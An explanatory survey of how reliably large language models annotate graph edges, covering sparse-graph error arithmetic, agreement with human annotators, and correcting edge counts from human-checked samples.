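# Reliability of language models as annotators of graph edges

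## What it means for a language model to label an edge

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. People use graphs to record which variables cause which, how the arguments in a debate bear on one another, or which database entries describe the same thing. Drawing a graph by hand is slow because somebody who knows the subject has to decide whether an edge belongs between each of many pairs of nodes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now make these decisions instead. The model receives two nodes and a question and returns a label, and a short script turns thousands of labels into a graph. The reliability of the graph depends a good deal on what share of the pairs have no edge, which is usually nearly all of them.

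An edge means different things in different graphs. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small causal example: viral exposure → infection → positive test. In this kind of graph, each edge points from a direct cause to its effect. An arrow from the positive test back to infection would be wrong because the test does not cause the infection. An arrow from exposure straight to the test would also be wrong because exposure affects the test only through infection.

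The edges in an argument map also have types, such as support and attack. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024), in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, give an example using three statements from a debate dataset. The statement that no baby should come into the world unwanted supports the statement that abortion should be legal, and the statement that abortion raises the risk of breast cancer attacks it. The attack edge belongs in the map even if the claim about cancer is false, because the edge records the statement's role in the debate.

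Product records make a simpler graph. Two shops may list the same phone under different titles, and an edge between the listings means "same product". This relation has no direction and is transitive, so if listing A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. The correct graph therefore consists of separate clusters in which every record has an edge to every other.

### From candidate pairs to a graph

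A language model usually labels edges between nodes that somebody has already identified. This is a significant assumption when the nodes are stretches of text. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) reports that its system performs much better when given the correct argument components, and that the main bottleneck is finding those components rather than linking them.

The next step is to choose the candidate pairs, which the model will label. A graph with n nodes has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so doubling the nodes roughly quadruples the work. Kumar and colleagues queried 12 models on every ordered pair in six causal graphs under five prompts, which took about 2.5 million queries. Most projects prune the pairs first. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, pair only statements from the same paragraph, on the ground that most argumentative relations in persuasive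 essays are local. People who match records use "blocking", in which a similarity filter that takes little compute sorts the records into groups, and the model labels only pairs within a group. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution*, point out that if the filter puts two matching records into different groups, no later step in the standard pipeline lets the model recover the match. A score computed only on the remaining pairs therefore overstates how well the whole pipeline performs.

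The simplest prompt that Kumar and colleagues use describes the domain, names two variables, and asks whether A causes B, requesting a yes or no with a percentage of confidence. Baba and Chudziak offer three labels (support, attack, none) and indicate direction by the order of the pair, so "does A support B" and "does B support A" are separate decisions. Gorur and colleagues leave out "none" and have models choose between support and attack for pairs that already have a relation, so a good score on that task is not evidence that a model would leave unrelated statements unlinked.

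Many prompts include labelled examples and are called few-shot prompts. Gorur and colleagues include four examples, and Kumar and colleagues include five. Other prompts have the model write out its reasoning before it gives its label, which is called a chain of thought. "Explanation" is a broader term for any stated reason for the label, whether it comes before or after the label.

A program then has to read the reply. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023), in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*, convert the answer to lower case and search it for "yes". Every other reply counts as a non-match, so a refusal or a long hedge becomes a missing edge. Kumar and colleagues retry once when a field is missing and drop the pairs that still lack a valid label, which make up fewer than 0.2% of responses.

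The last step is assembling the labels into a graph, which can multiply mistakes. Kumar and colleagues add an edge for each "yes", with no rule to stop the graph from containing both A → B and B → A. Record matching usually imposes transitivity, so if A matches B and B matches C, then A must match C. Suppose the model has correctly built two clusters of five listings each and then wrongly matches one listing from each. Transitivity merges the clusters, and that one false edge becomes 25. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) describes the rule as helpful when the matcher is well calibrated and catastrophic when it produces many false matches.

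A model that labels edges in this way is an annotator, the general term for anyone who attaches labels to data. Researchers call a model a judge when it assesses existing text, for instance by deciding which of two answers is better or whether a summary fits its source. The roles overlap, for example, when a model decides whether a passage supports a relation, and findings about judges apply most safely to this kind of edge labelling.

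### Memory and supplied evidence

Kumar and colleagues' prompts contain no measurements or text about the case at hand, so the model's answers about infection and test results come from its training and are judgements from memory. The model judges from supplied evidence when the question is about a passage, a pair of records or a reasoning trace included in the prompt.

In practice, a model can label edges using both a supplied text and its internal knowledge. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses one prompt that tells the model to rely solely on its internal knowledge, and another that supplies a passage and tells the model to use both. A prompt in *iTAG* (2026) likewise invites inference from "the text and common sense reasoning", though it requests the whole graph at once, as a matrix of zeros and ones, instead of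 pair by pair. The text may also leave out parts of the graph. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) grades how explicitly each source text mentions the nodes of its causal graph, and some nodes do not appear in the text at all. Models did worse where explicit mentions were sparse, though they struggled with the most explicit texts too.

The same model can score quite differently depending on whether it judges an edge from memory or from evidence in the prompt. Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026), in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, tested two small OpenAI models on 300 claims about DBpedia, a knowledge graph (a graph whose typed edges state facts about people, places and things). GPT-4o-mini judged 71.67% of the claims correctly from memory and 84.33% with the relevant part of the graph in the prompt. GPT-4.1-mini went from 74.67%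 to 84.00%. The prompt with evidence also contained ten worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the gains cannot be attributed to the evidence alone. GPT-4.1-mini did not improve on claims that require chaining several edges, where its accuracy was 73.03% in both conditions.

In a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) found more mixed results. They had small models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, check 13,530 facts from three knowledge graphs, with and without passages retrieved from the web. On one dataset, FactBench, retrieval raised Qwen2.5's F1 score on true facts from 0.55 to 0.89 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when a model misses items or adds wrong ones). On DBpedia, retrieval lowered Gemma2's score on true facts from 0.85 to 0.79. Shami and colleagues suspect that DBpedia's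 wide variety of relation types makes relevant passages harder to find.

An error also means something different in each setting. When the prompt includes the evidence, an edge is false if the evidence does not contain it, which a reader can check. When the model answers from memory, researchers score it against a reference graph, usually built by experts, and count an edge as false if that graph lacks it. Experts choose what to include in the graph, and Kumar and colleagues concede that some edges they count as false may be causally plausible.

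### Reliable is not the same as right

A label is reliable if the model gives it again when someone repeats or rewords the question, and valid if it is correct. The effect of repetition is easy to measure. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, asks a model each question 50 times and counts how often the verdict flips. This doesn't test validity, because a model can return the same wrong edge every time.

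*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the invariance and sensitivity of language models used as judges. Invariance is the share of harmless edits, such as a change of style, that leave the verdict unchanged. Sensitivity is the share of edits to the meaning that change the verdict. A judge needs both, because it could get perfect invariance by never changing its verdict, or perfect sensitivity by changing it after every edit. Across seven judges, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319. The judges were deciding whether scientific claims overreach their evidence, so these figures do not carry over to edge labeling, though the same test can be used there. Rephrasing "infection" as "being infected" should leave an edge's label unchanged, while swapping cause and effect should change it.

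Agreement between models is limited evidence that their labels capture the intended relation. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a study meant to count the falsehoods its AI agents asserted. The judge was asked to identify any statement incompatible with the facts, so it also counted agents who were only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges all reproduced the failure because the question they were given was the wrong one. Similarly, someone who wants direct causes but asks whether two variables are "related" can expect stable, unanimous labels for a different graph.

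Checking validity requires comparing the model's labels with correct ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, assesses validity with accuracy and Cohen's kappa, and tests separately for biases such as a preference for the first answer. The choice of measure matters a lot for graphs.

### Counting errors when most pairs have no edge

A directed graph with 200 nodes has 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs. Suppose 400 of them are true edges, and a model finds 90% of these but wrongly labels 5% of the unlinked pairs as linked. The model seems good at first glance. Its labels break down as follows:

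| | True edge | No edge | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model asserts an edge | 360 | 1,970 | 2,330 |
| Model asserts no edge | 40 | 37,430 | 37,470 |
| Total | 400 | 39,400 | 39,800 |

Write TP for the true edges found (360), FP for the false edges (1,970), FN for the true edges missed (40) and TN for the pairs correctly left unlinked (37,430). The standard measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
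|---|---|---:|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pairs | 0.95 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.05 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.15 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.26 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.25 |

Accuracy is 95%, but about 85% of the edges in the finished graph are false. Accuracy is nearly useless here because only 1% of the pairs have an edge, so a program that answered "no" to every pair would be 99% accurate without finding any edges.

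Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The observed agreement, p_o, is 0.9495. The chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement expected if the "edge" labels from the model and the reference graph were each shuffled at random among the pairs. The model labels 5.85% of pairs as edges and the reference graph 1.01%, so p_e = 0.0585 × 0.0101 + 0.9415 × 0.9899, or about 0.9326. Kappa is then (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), or about 0.25, which is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

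Precision collapses because the false-positive rate applies to 39,400 pairs and recall to only 400. In general,

true edges found / false edges = (recall / false-positive rate) × (true edges / unlinked pairs).

In the example, the model returns 18 × (400 / 39,400), or about 0.18, true edges for each false one. Better recall barely helps, since a model that found all 400 edges would still have a precision of 17%. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the model could return only 40 false edges, a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, which is a fiftieth of its current rate. On real causal graphs, Kumar and colleagues measured false-positive rates several times higher than 5%.

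The same arithmetic makes it hard to infer a model's precision on a graph from its precision on a benchmark. Abt-Buy, one of the product test sets that Peeters and colleagues use, contains 206 matches and 1,000 non-matches. They chose sets with many matches because scores based on a handful are unstable. The model from the example would have a precision of 79% on Abt-Buy. Munin1, a medical graph in the collection of Kumar and colleagues, has 186 nodes, 273 edges and 34,410 ordered pairs, and the same model would have a precision of 13% on it. Sparse graphs also tend to get sparser as they grow, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of edges.

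This problem affects any rare label, including "false" in a set of mostly true facts. About 99% of the 1,386 facts that Shami and colleagues took from the knowledge graph YAGO are true, and every model scored an F1 between 0.01 and 0.03 on the few false ones. They attribute this to a bias towards answering "true". That bias cannot fully explain the low scores, because Qwen2.5, answering from memory, had an F1 of only 0.42 on the true facts, which implies that it rejected roughly 1,000 of them. Even if it had also identified all of the roughly 14 false facts, its incorrect "false" answers would have far outnumbered the correct ones.

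There are three views on what to do with a model's edges. Some people think the labels are already good enough to replace human ones. Others would use them only with a sample of pairs that people have checked, which can reveal the error rates and help correct a count such as the 2,330 edges above. Sceptics think the labels reflect association rather than the relation in the question, and Kumar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about causal graphs.

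## The case for letting model labels replace human ones

Even experts often disagree when they label the same edges. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), two domain experts independently judged 274 typed links that GPT-4o had proposed between scientific concepts. They agreed on 90.5% of the links (kappa 0.723). If a benchmark treated one expert's labels as the truth, a model that agreed with those labels as often as the other expert did would still be marked wrong on about a tenth of the links.

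The case for replacing human labels rests on whether a model agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This seems a fairer test than perfect agreement, which nobody expects between two human annotators. If the model passes, there is little reason to keep paying for human labels.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical rule. For each human annotator, the researcher estimates how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does, and how often the person matches them at least as well as the model. The researcher then adds a small margin, ε, to the model's score because the model is cheaper than a person. The model "wins" against the annotator if its adjusted score is significantly higher, and it may replace human annotators if it wins against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026)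 adapts the test to projects in which different people label different items. It checks whether agreement in a mixed panel of people and the model is about as high as in an all-human panel. Around 100 labelled items are often enough.

The most ambitious defence of replacing human labels with model labels concerns texts, not edges. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes/no classification tasks from 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen models and three human coders labelled the texts using the same written rules. The recent models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree on the texts that divided the coders, and clarifying a vague rule raised agreement both among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude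 that much apparent model error is ambiguity in the text or the rule, so a human label shouldn't automatically be preferred when it differs from a model's.

This reasoning plausibly applies to edges too, since whether one statement attacks another or merely qualifies it also depends on the labelling rule. Two weaknesses of the study are that its authors were the three coders and that GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, helped write the rules. However, the main findings held when the authors used the more detailed original rules from three studies.

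### An early test on shopping data

In *Knowledge Graph Completion Models are Few-shot Learners*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) at Walmart made the case for replacing human edge labels with model labels. They asked models to label pairs of product types as "complementary" (people use the products together), "substitutable" (one can stand in for the other) or "irrelevant". They tested Google's PaLM on 1,045 pairs of electronics types, and both PaLM and GPT-3.5 on 400 pairs of grocery types. The prompts gave only the names of the product types, so the models answered from memory. The reference labels came from a consensus of crowd workers.

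PaLM's accuracy on electronics depended heavily on the prompt. A basic prompt that set out the task and the answer format scored 0.575. Defining the relations raised this to 0.676, and adding three labelled examples per relation raised it to 0.738. With five examples, accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.725. On groceries, PaLM did best with five examples, at 0.739, compared with 0.666 for GPT-3.5.

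These scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 1,045 electronics pairs, 769 were irrelevant, so a program that always answered "irrelevant" would have scored 0.736, almost the same as PaLM's best result. Unlike that program, PaLM did find edges. With three examples, it found 63% of the complementary ones, but only 51% of the pairs it labeled complementary were correct. With the basic prompt, that figure was 39%, and the better prompts helped mainly by removing false edges.

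Chen and colleagues then compared PaLM with two individual people who had different cultural backgrounds and plenty of online shopping experience. The figures below are the share of pairs on which two annotators gave the same label.

| | Electronics | Groceries |
|---|---:|---:|
| PaLM and labeller 1 | 0.687 | 0.547 |
| PaLM and labeller 2 | 0.740 | 0.665 |
| Labeller 1 and labeller 2 | 0.760 | 0.598 |

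PaLM was a little behind the human benchmark on electronics and roughly level with it on groceries. But the grocery benchmark is low, because the two people disagreed on 40% of the pairs. Matching it means that PaLM's labels differed from a person's about as often as the two people's labels differed from each other.

In a further test, both human labellers relabelled the pairs after reading PaLM's labels and explanations. Labeller 1 changed 110 labels, including 62 from "irrelevant" to "complementary". For example, Labeller 1 first saw no connection between yogurt and fresh dips, but changed the label after reading that both can serve as a snack or appetizer. Labeller 1's agreement with PaLM on groceries rose from 0.547 to 0.82. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations improve labels, which may well be true. But the higher agreement isn't evidence that PaLM matches human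 judgement, because Labeller 1 had already seen PaLM's answers.

The paper concludes that the models are good enough to replace human labelling, but its results better support replacing older software. PaLM beat every specialised graph model in the comparison by at least 40.6%, partly because those models had few labelled pairs to learn from. Gorur and colleagues found a similar advantage on argument edges a year later. Llama 2 70B averaged an F1 of 75 out of 100 across ten datasets, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a smaller, older language model) averaged 68.

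### Agreement studies from 2026

Newer studies compare models with people more directly. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), Acharya, Zhang and colleagues used a Gemini model to extract triplets from research papers. A triplet is a typed edge written as subject, relation and object, such as "CESM2, has component, CAM6", where CESM2 is a climate model and CAM6 is its atmospheric part. Three annotators with PhDs and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the passage quoted for each of 1,000 triplets supported it. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.616 to 0.689 between pairs of people and 0.640 to 0.700 between Gemini and each person. By this measure, Gemini was as good as a fourth annotator. Using it to check 27,900 triplets in the full project cost about $3.

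Gemini's kappa against the majority vote of the three people was higher, at 0.798. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so this doesn't mean that Gemini was better than the annotators. The effect can be large. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts who looked for fabricated values in transcripts had a kappa of 0.398 with each other, but an automated judge had a kappa of 0.707 with their majority vote. The fair comparison for Gemini's 0.798 would be one person's agreement with a majority vote of other people.

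The climate sample was also unbalanced, with about 94% of its triplets valid. Gemini and the majority disagreed on only 23 of the 1,000. Based on the kappa, both rejected about 49 triplets, so the evidence that Gemini can identify invalid edges comes from roughly 70 cases.

The result also depends on the prompt. Acharya and colleagues use one Gemini 2.5 Flash prompt to filter triplets and another to evaluate them. The human majority accepted 79% of the sampled triplets that the filter had rejected, which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.798 unless the kappa comes from the evaluation prompt. Validating a model under one prompt and then trusting it under another would therefore be a mistake.

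*Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians and language models as annotators of directed edges. Language models wrote short case histories of fictional patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. The edges linked five components of a psychological theory of the disorder, including triggers, traumatic memory and a sense of current threat, which gives 20 possible edges. Two clinical raters and two DeepSeek V4 models judged whether each edge was present in 150 case histories, making 3,000 judgements each. Agreement was measured with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is less sensitive to imbalance between the labels. It averaged 0.673 between a clinician and a model, and was 0.631 between the two clinicians. The difference means little because the human benchmark comes from a single pair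 of people.

This study also had an answer key for 50 of the case histories, because the models that wrote them had each been given a graph to express. Oren and colleagues scored each rater against these graphs with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. The two clinicians scored 0.41 and 0.32, and the DeepSeek models scored 0.38 and 0.32. The models did about as well as the clinicians, which supports replacement. But no rater recovered the intended graphs well, perhaps in part because the writing models didn't always express them clearly.

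In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to label edges between the steps of a model's written reasoning. An edge records how a later step depends on an earlier one, with types such as "inference" and "repetition". The researchers checked 95 of Llama's labels, including some "none" labels, against the majority vote of one of the paper's authors, an outsider and Anthropic's Claude Fable. Llama's kappa with this majority was 0.82. It agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.83 and 0.77 compared with their 0.81. Claude Fable's kappas with the two people were similar, at 0.84 and 0.78.

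The most recent result comes from *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, November 2026), in which annotators linked phrases in car adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue, choosing from about 16 candidates. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a kappa of 0.682 with the human labels on 1,301 phrases, compared with 0.641 between pairs of people. The human figure comes from just 108 phrases that more than one person had labelled, and Ventirozos and colleagues claim only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator. Exact agreement fell from 74% when the human had chosen one feature to 14% when the human had chosen four or more. The researchers audited these disagreements and attributed most of them to human mistakes.

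The comparisons with individual people are as follows (figures are kappa except where marked).

| Edge | Model | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Climate triplet supported by a passage | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.640–0.700 | 0.616–0.689 |
| Directed link in a case history | DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 0.647–0.699 (AC1) | 0.631 (AC1) |
| Dependency between reasoning steps | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77–0.83 | 0.81 |
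| Dependency between reasoning steps | Claude Fable | 0.78–0.84 | 0.81 |
| Advert phrase linked to a car feature | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.682 | 0.641 |

Other studies report similar levels of agreement. In *Beyond Chunk-Local Extraction* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro's judgments of whether 100 triplets were factually correct had a kappa of 0.765 with the human majority vote. *AutoPKG* (2026) compares five models with human labels on 2,000 decisions about how to edit a product graph. GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.799, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.635, so some models are much better substitutes for human annotators than others.

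The strongest current models have mostly served as auditors. Ventirozos and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra to check 1,445 of the links Gemini had made. Claude rejected 1.5% and GPT 2.3%. This suggests that few of Gemini's links are wrong, though the audit used no human labels and didn't look for missing links.

There is fairly good evidence that a model can stand in for one more annotator when checking a proposed edge against a short text. Replacing every human annotator on a graph would require stronger evidence.

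### How independent the human labels are

A model's agreement with people is informative only if the people chose their labels independently. In *GRID* (2026), which covers graphs of computer-security reports, three reviewers saw a model's verdict on each edge and marked whether they agreed. Agreement was 86.0% on 378 items. Some reviewers may have accepted verdicts they wouldn't have reached themselves, much as the Walmart labeller moved towards PaLM.

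The reference labels for reasoning steps have a different problem, because Claude Fable supplied one of the three votes. The two people disagreed on 15 of the 95 edges, and those edges could have no majority without Claude's vote. The kappa of 0.82 therefore partly measures agreement between two models. Banfi and colleagues also showed the annotators a few practice examples with Llama's labels attached. But Llama's agreement with each person separately doesn't depend on Claude's vote and is still close to the human benchmark.

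In the car study, earlier Gemini models proposed the phrases and helped choose the candidate features that human annotators saw. The researchers also tuned the prompt on the same 1,301 phrases they used to measure agreement, which probably raised the measured agreement a little. Later, they removed two annotators who had agreed poorly with Gemini and replaced their 30 records with Gemini's labels. They reviewed these records by hand and found that both annotators had misunderstood the task. Still, anyone who used the cleaned dataset to test Gemini would be comparing some of Gemini's labels with themselves.

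The human labels in the climate and clinical studies are more independent, because the annotators judged the edges without seeing a model's answer. However, the climate annotators only saw triplets that Gemini had already extracted, so their labels can identify false edges but not edges that Gemini missed.

### From a sample to a whole graph

A model can match people on a sample and still build a much worse graph. Suppose a test contains 100 linked pairs and 100 unlinked ones. A cautious annotator misses 20 of the edges and adds no false ones. A liberal annotator finds every edge but also links 20 of the unlinked pairs. Both have 90% accuracy and a kappa of 0.80. The 200-node graph from the previous section has 400 edges and 39,400 unlinked pairs. At the same error rates, the cautious annotator would return 320 true edges and no false ones, while the liberal annotator would return 400 true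 edges and 7,880 false ones.

It matters whether models and people make the same kinds of mistakes, and in the Walmart study they didn't. On electronics, PaLM produced about five times as many substitutable edges as labeller 1 and more than twice as many as labeller 2. This barely affects overall agreement because substitutable pairs are so rare.

The sample of reasoning steps is also hard to extrapolate from. Banfi and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of most of Llama's labels so that common labels wouldn't crowd out the others. Llama asserted 76 edges in the sample, and the majority thought that 72 of those pairs were linked, though sometimes by another type of edge. It labelled another 19 pairs as unlinked, and the majority saw an edge in three of them. A trace with 60 steps has 1,770 pairs to label. If Llama called 1,500 of them unlinked and was wrong at the same rate, it would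 miss about 240 edges, though the true number could be far higher or lower because the rate comes from only 19 cases.

High raw agreement is easy to achieve when most items in a sample have the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model agreed with people on 95.7% of labels and people agreed with each other on 92.6%, but the kappa between people was just 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct".

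The 2026 comparisons in the table all test judgement from supplied evidence. A model that can tell whether a passage links two variables may not know whether one causes the other when it sees only their names. The Walmart study tested judgement from memory, but it used 2023 models, which on electronics did barely better than always giving the same answer. The newer results therefore offer little support for replacing experts who draw a causal graph from their own knowledge.

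### When people are a poor benchmark

Matching human annotators means little if they are unreliable. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, a model beat trainee linguists and performed about as well as a senior researcher. But overall agreement was so low that, according to the paper, neither the human nor the model labels were reliable enough to train a classifier. For this reason, *AltRA-Test* recommends always reporting human agreement alongside the test's result.

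Defenders of replacement can reply that unreliable human labels are a reason to write better rules, and that the model is no worse than the human labels it would replace. This is reasonable when each edge would otherwise get one human label. It is weaker when several people would label each edge, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out in a vote. A single model applied to every pair can repeat the same mistake across the whole graph.

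Agreement also can't reveal mistakes that people and models share. If two annotators and a model all drew the mistaken arrow from viral exposure straight to the positive test, they would agree perfectly, and the model would pass the replacement test.

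## The case for using model labels only with a human-checked sample

A language model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still add many false edges to a graph. Many researchers therefore treat the model as a measuring instrument, like a medical test that misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. Doctors can use such a test if they know its error rates. On this view, a model's labels are usable once people have checked a sample by hand and estimated the error rates for that task and prompt.

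### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

The most extensive evidence for this view comes from Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing, from 21 social science datasets. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, with five to seven prompts per task. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with model labels. They counted a conclusion from model labels as wrong if those labels showed a difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

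Labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, the average of the error rates for cases with and without a real difference. GPT-4o's labels, for example, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where there was none. Where there was a real difference, they failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed it another 4% of the time. Labels from the smallest models led to wrong conclusions about 50% of the time, hardly better than the 53% for random labels.

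Accurate labels didn't guarantee correct conclusions. One task had an F1 of 0.96 and still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time, and another with an F1 of 0.93 did so 50% of the time. A few wrong labels can change whether a result near the threshold is statistically significant, and errors that fall mostly on one group can create a false difference between groups. Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between the risk of wrong conclusions and how well human annotators agreed with each other. Models that passed the alternative annotator test could also still produce wrong conclusions. These findings weaken the case for replacing human annotators with models, which relies on such comparisons.

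Prompt choice accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in risk, but this figure may understate its importance. The statistical model explained only about 15% of the total variance. It also included accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt reduced risk by making the labels more accurate, that reduction would be attributed to accuracy. And a prompt that makes little difference on average can still change a particular result. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a dishonest researcher could have found a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had no real one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models only lowered this to 70%.

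With 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers would find a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% if they relied on model labels or mixed them with human ones without any correction. This comparison slightly overstates the value of the small sample, because 100 labels rarely show a significant difference at all. Even random labels had a false-positive rate of just 8%, but they missed 93% of the real differences. More persuasively, 1,000 human labels used alone reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that included model labels.

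Baumann and colleagues also tested two statistical methods that use a human-checked sample to correct for the model's errors. One brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. However, the corrections missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than the uncorrected mixture.

These results are about labelling texts, and the newest models in the study are from the generation of GPT-4o and Qwen3, so 31% is not an estimate of the risk for edges today. But errors produce false conclusions about edges in the same way. Suppose two groups of nodes each have edges between 1% of their pairs. A model finds 90% of the edges in both groups, but its false-positive rate is 1% in the first and 3% in the second. It will link 1.9% of the pairs in the first group and 3.9% in the second, so the second will look twice as dense. Labelling more pairs with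 the model would only make this false difference more statistically significant.

### Where the errors fall

*Where LLM Annotators Fail* (Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that a model's errors cluster by region of a graph, although it studied labels for nodes rather than edges. The models sorted nodes, such as research papers, into subject classes. In DBLP, a graph of computer science publications, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers in the "Database" class. When the researchers divided the nodes into clusters with similar content and connections, accuracy within that class ranged from 21.6% in one cluster to 81.0% in another. They found no such pattern when they repeated the analysis on artificial labels whose error rates didn't depend on the cluster, so the clustering method probably didn't create it. GPT-5.4-mini, a much newer model, still made uneven errors on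 at least two of the study's five graphs.

Edge errors seem likely to cluster in the same way, though this study didn't test that. If they do, a single false-positive rate could be wrong for most parts of a graph. Checkers would then need to sample each region separately, and a sample big enough for the whole graph may be too small for any one region.

Thapaliya and colleagues try to avoid human checking. Their method, CANE, rates a node's label as more reliable if the model has given the same label to the node's neighbours and to nodes with similar content. This improved the final classification on most of the graphs. But they acknowledge that CANE can overestimate the reliability of labels where the model has mislabelled a whole neighbourhood in the same way, which is where a human check would be most valuable.

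In an earlier method, described in *Label-Free Node Classification on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) asked the model how confident it was in each label so that they could drop the doubtful ones. They found that accuracy fell as nodes got further from the centre of their cluster. They warn that dropping doubtful labels can distort the mix of labels and make the remaining nodes less diverse. The same filter on edges could leave a graph with mostly obvious links.

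Errors also compound when a graph imposes transitivity. Suppose a database contains two phones with 100 listings each. The 200 listings form 19,900 pairs, of which 9,900 join listings of the same phone and 10,000 join listings of different phones. A model that finds every match and has a false-positive rate of 0.1% will add about ten false links, for an accuracy of 99.95%. But a single false link merges the two phones into one cluster, where all 10,000 pairs of different phones become false edges, about half of the total.

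A random sample is little help here. If the errors are independent, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 200,000 for the two phones to have a 95% chance of staying separate. To confirm a rate that low, people would have to check nearly 600,000 non-matches without finding an error.

### Correcting the number of edges

A checked sample can correct an estimate of how many edges there are. The edges that a model asserts are a mixture of true edges it has found and unlinked pairs it has wrongly linked:

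observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate).

Here, the observed rate is the share of pairs that the model labels as edges, and the true rate is the share that really are edges. Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states the correction in this form and notes that it requires recall to be higher than the false-positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it and credits Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

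The correction recovers the true number of edges in the 200-node graph if the error rates are exact. The model labels 2,330 of the 39,800 pairs as edges. A false-positive rate of 5% on every pair would produce 1,990 edges, which is 340 fewer. Dividing 340 by 0.85, the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, gives the true count of 400.

In practice, the error rates come from a sample. Suppose people checked 300 unlinked pairs and found that the model had linked 15 of them. The estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. At the bottom of this interval, the formula gives about 1,500 edges. Anywhere above 5.85%, it gives a negative number, which in practice means an estimate of zero. The estimate is extremely sensitive to what the checkers happen to find:

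| False links among 300 unlinked pairs | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated number of edges |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 2.7% | 1,450 |
| 14 | 4.7% | 550 |
| 15 | 5.0% | 400 |
| 16 | 5.3% | 240 |
| 18 | 6.0% | 0 |

Recall matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise from 400 to about 450. The checkers should therefore spend most of their time on unlinked pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximate rule for dividing the work. Under that rule, the checkers in this example would review about 11 unlinked pairs for every linked one.

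The correction helps more when the label is more common. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, using 200 human-checked items and true rates from 0 to 1. The intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

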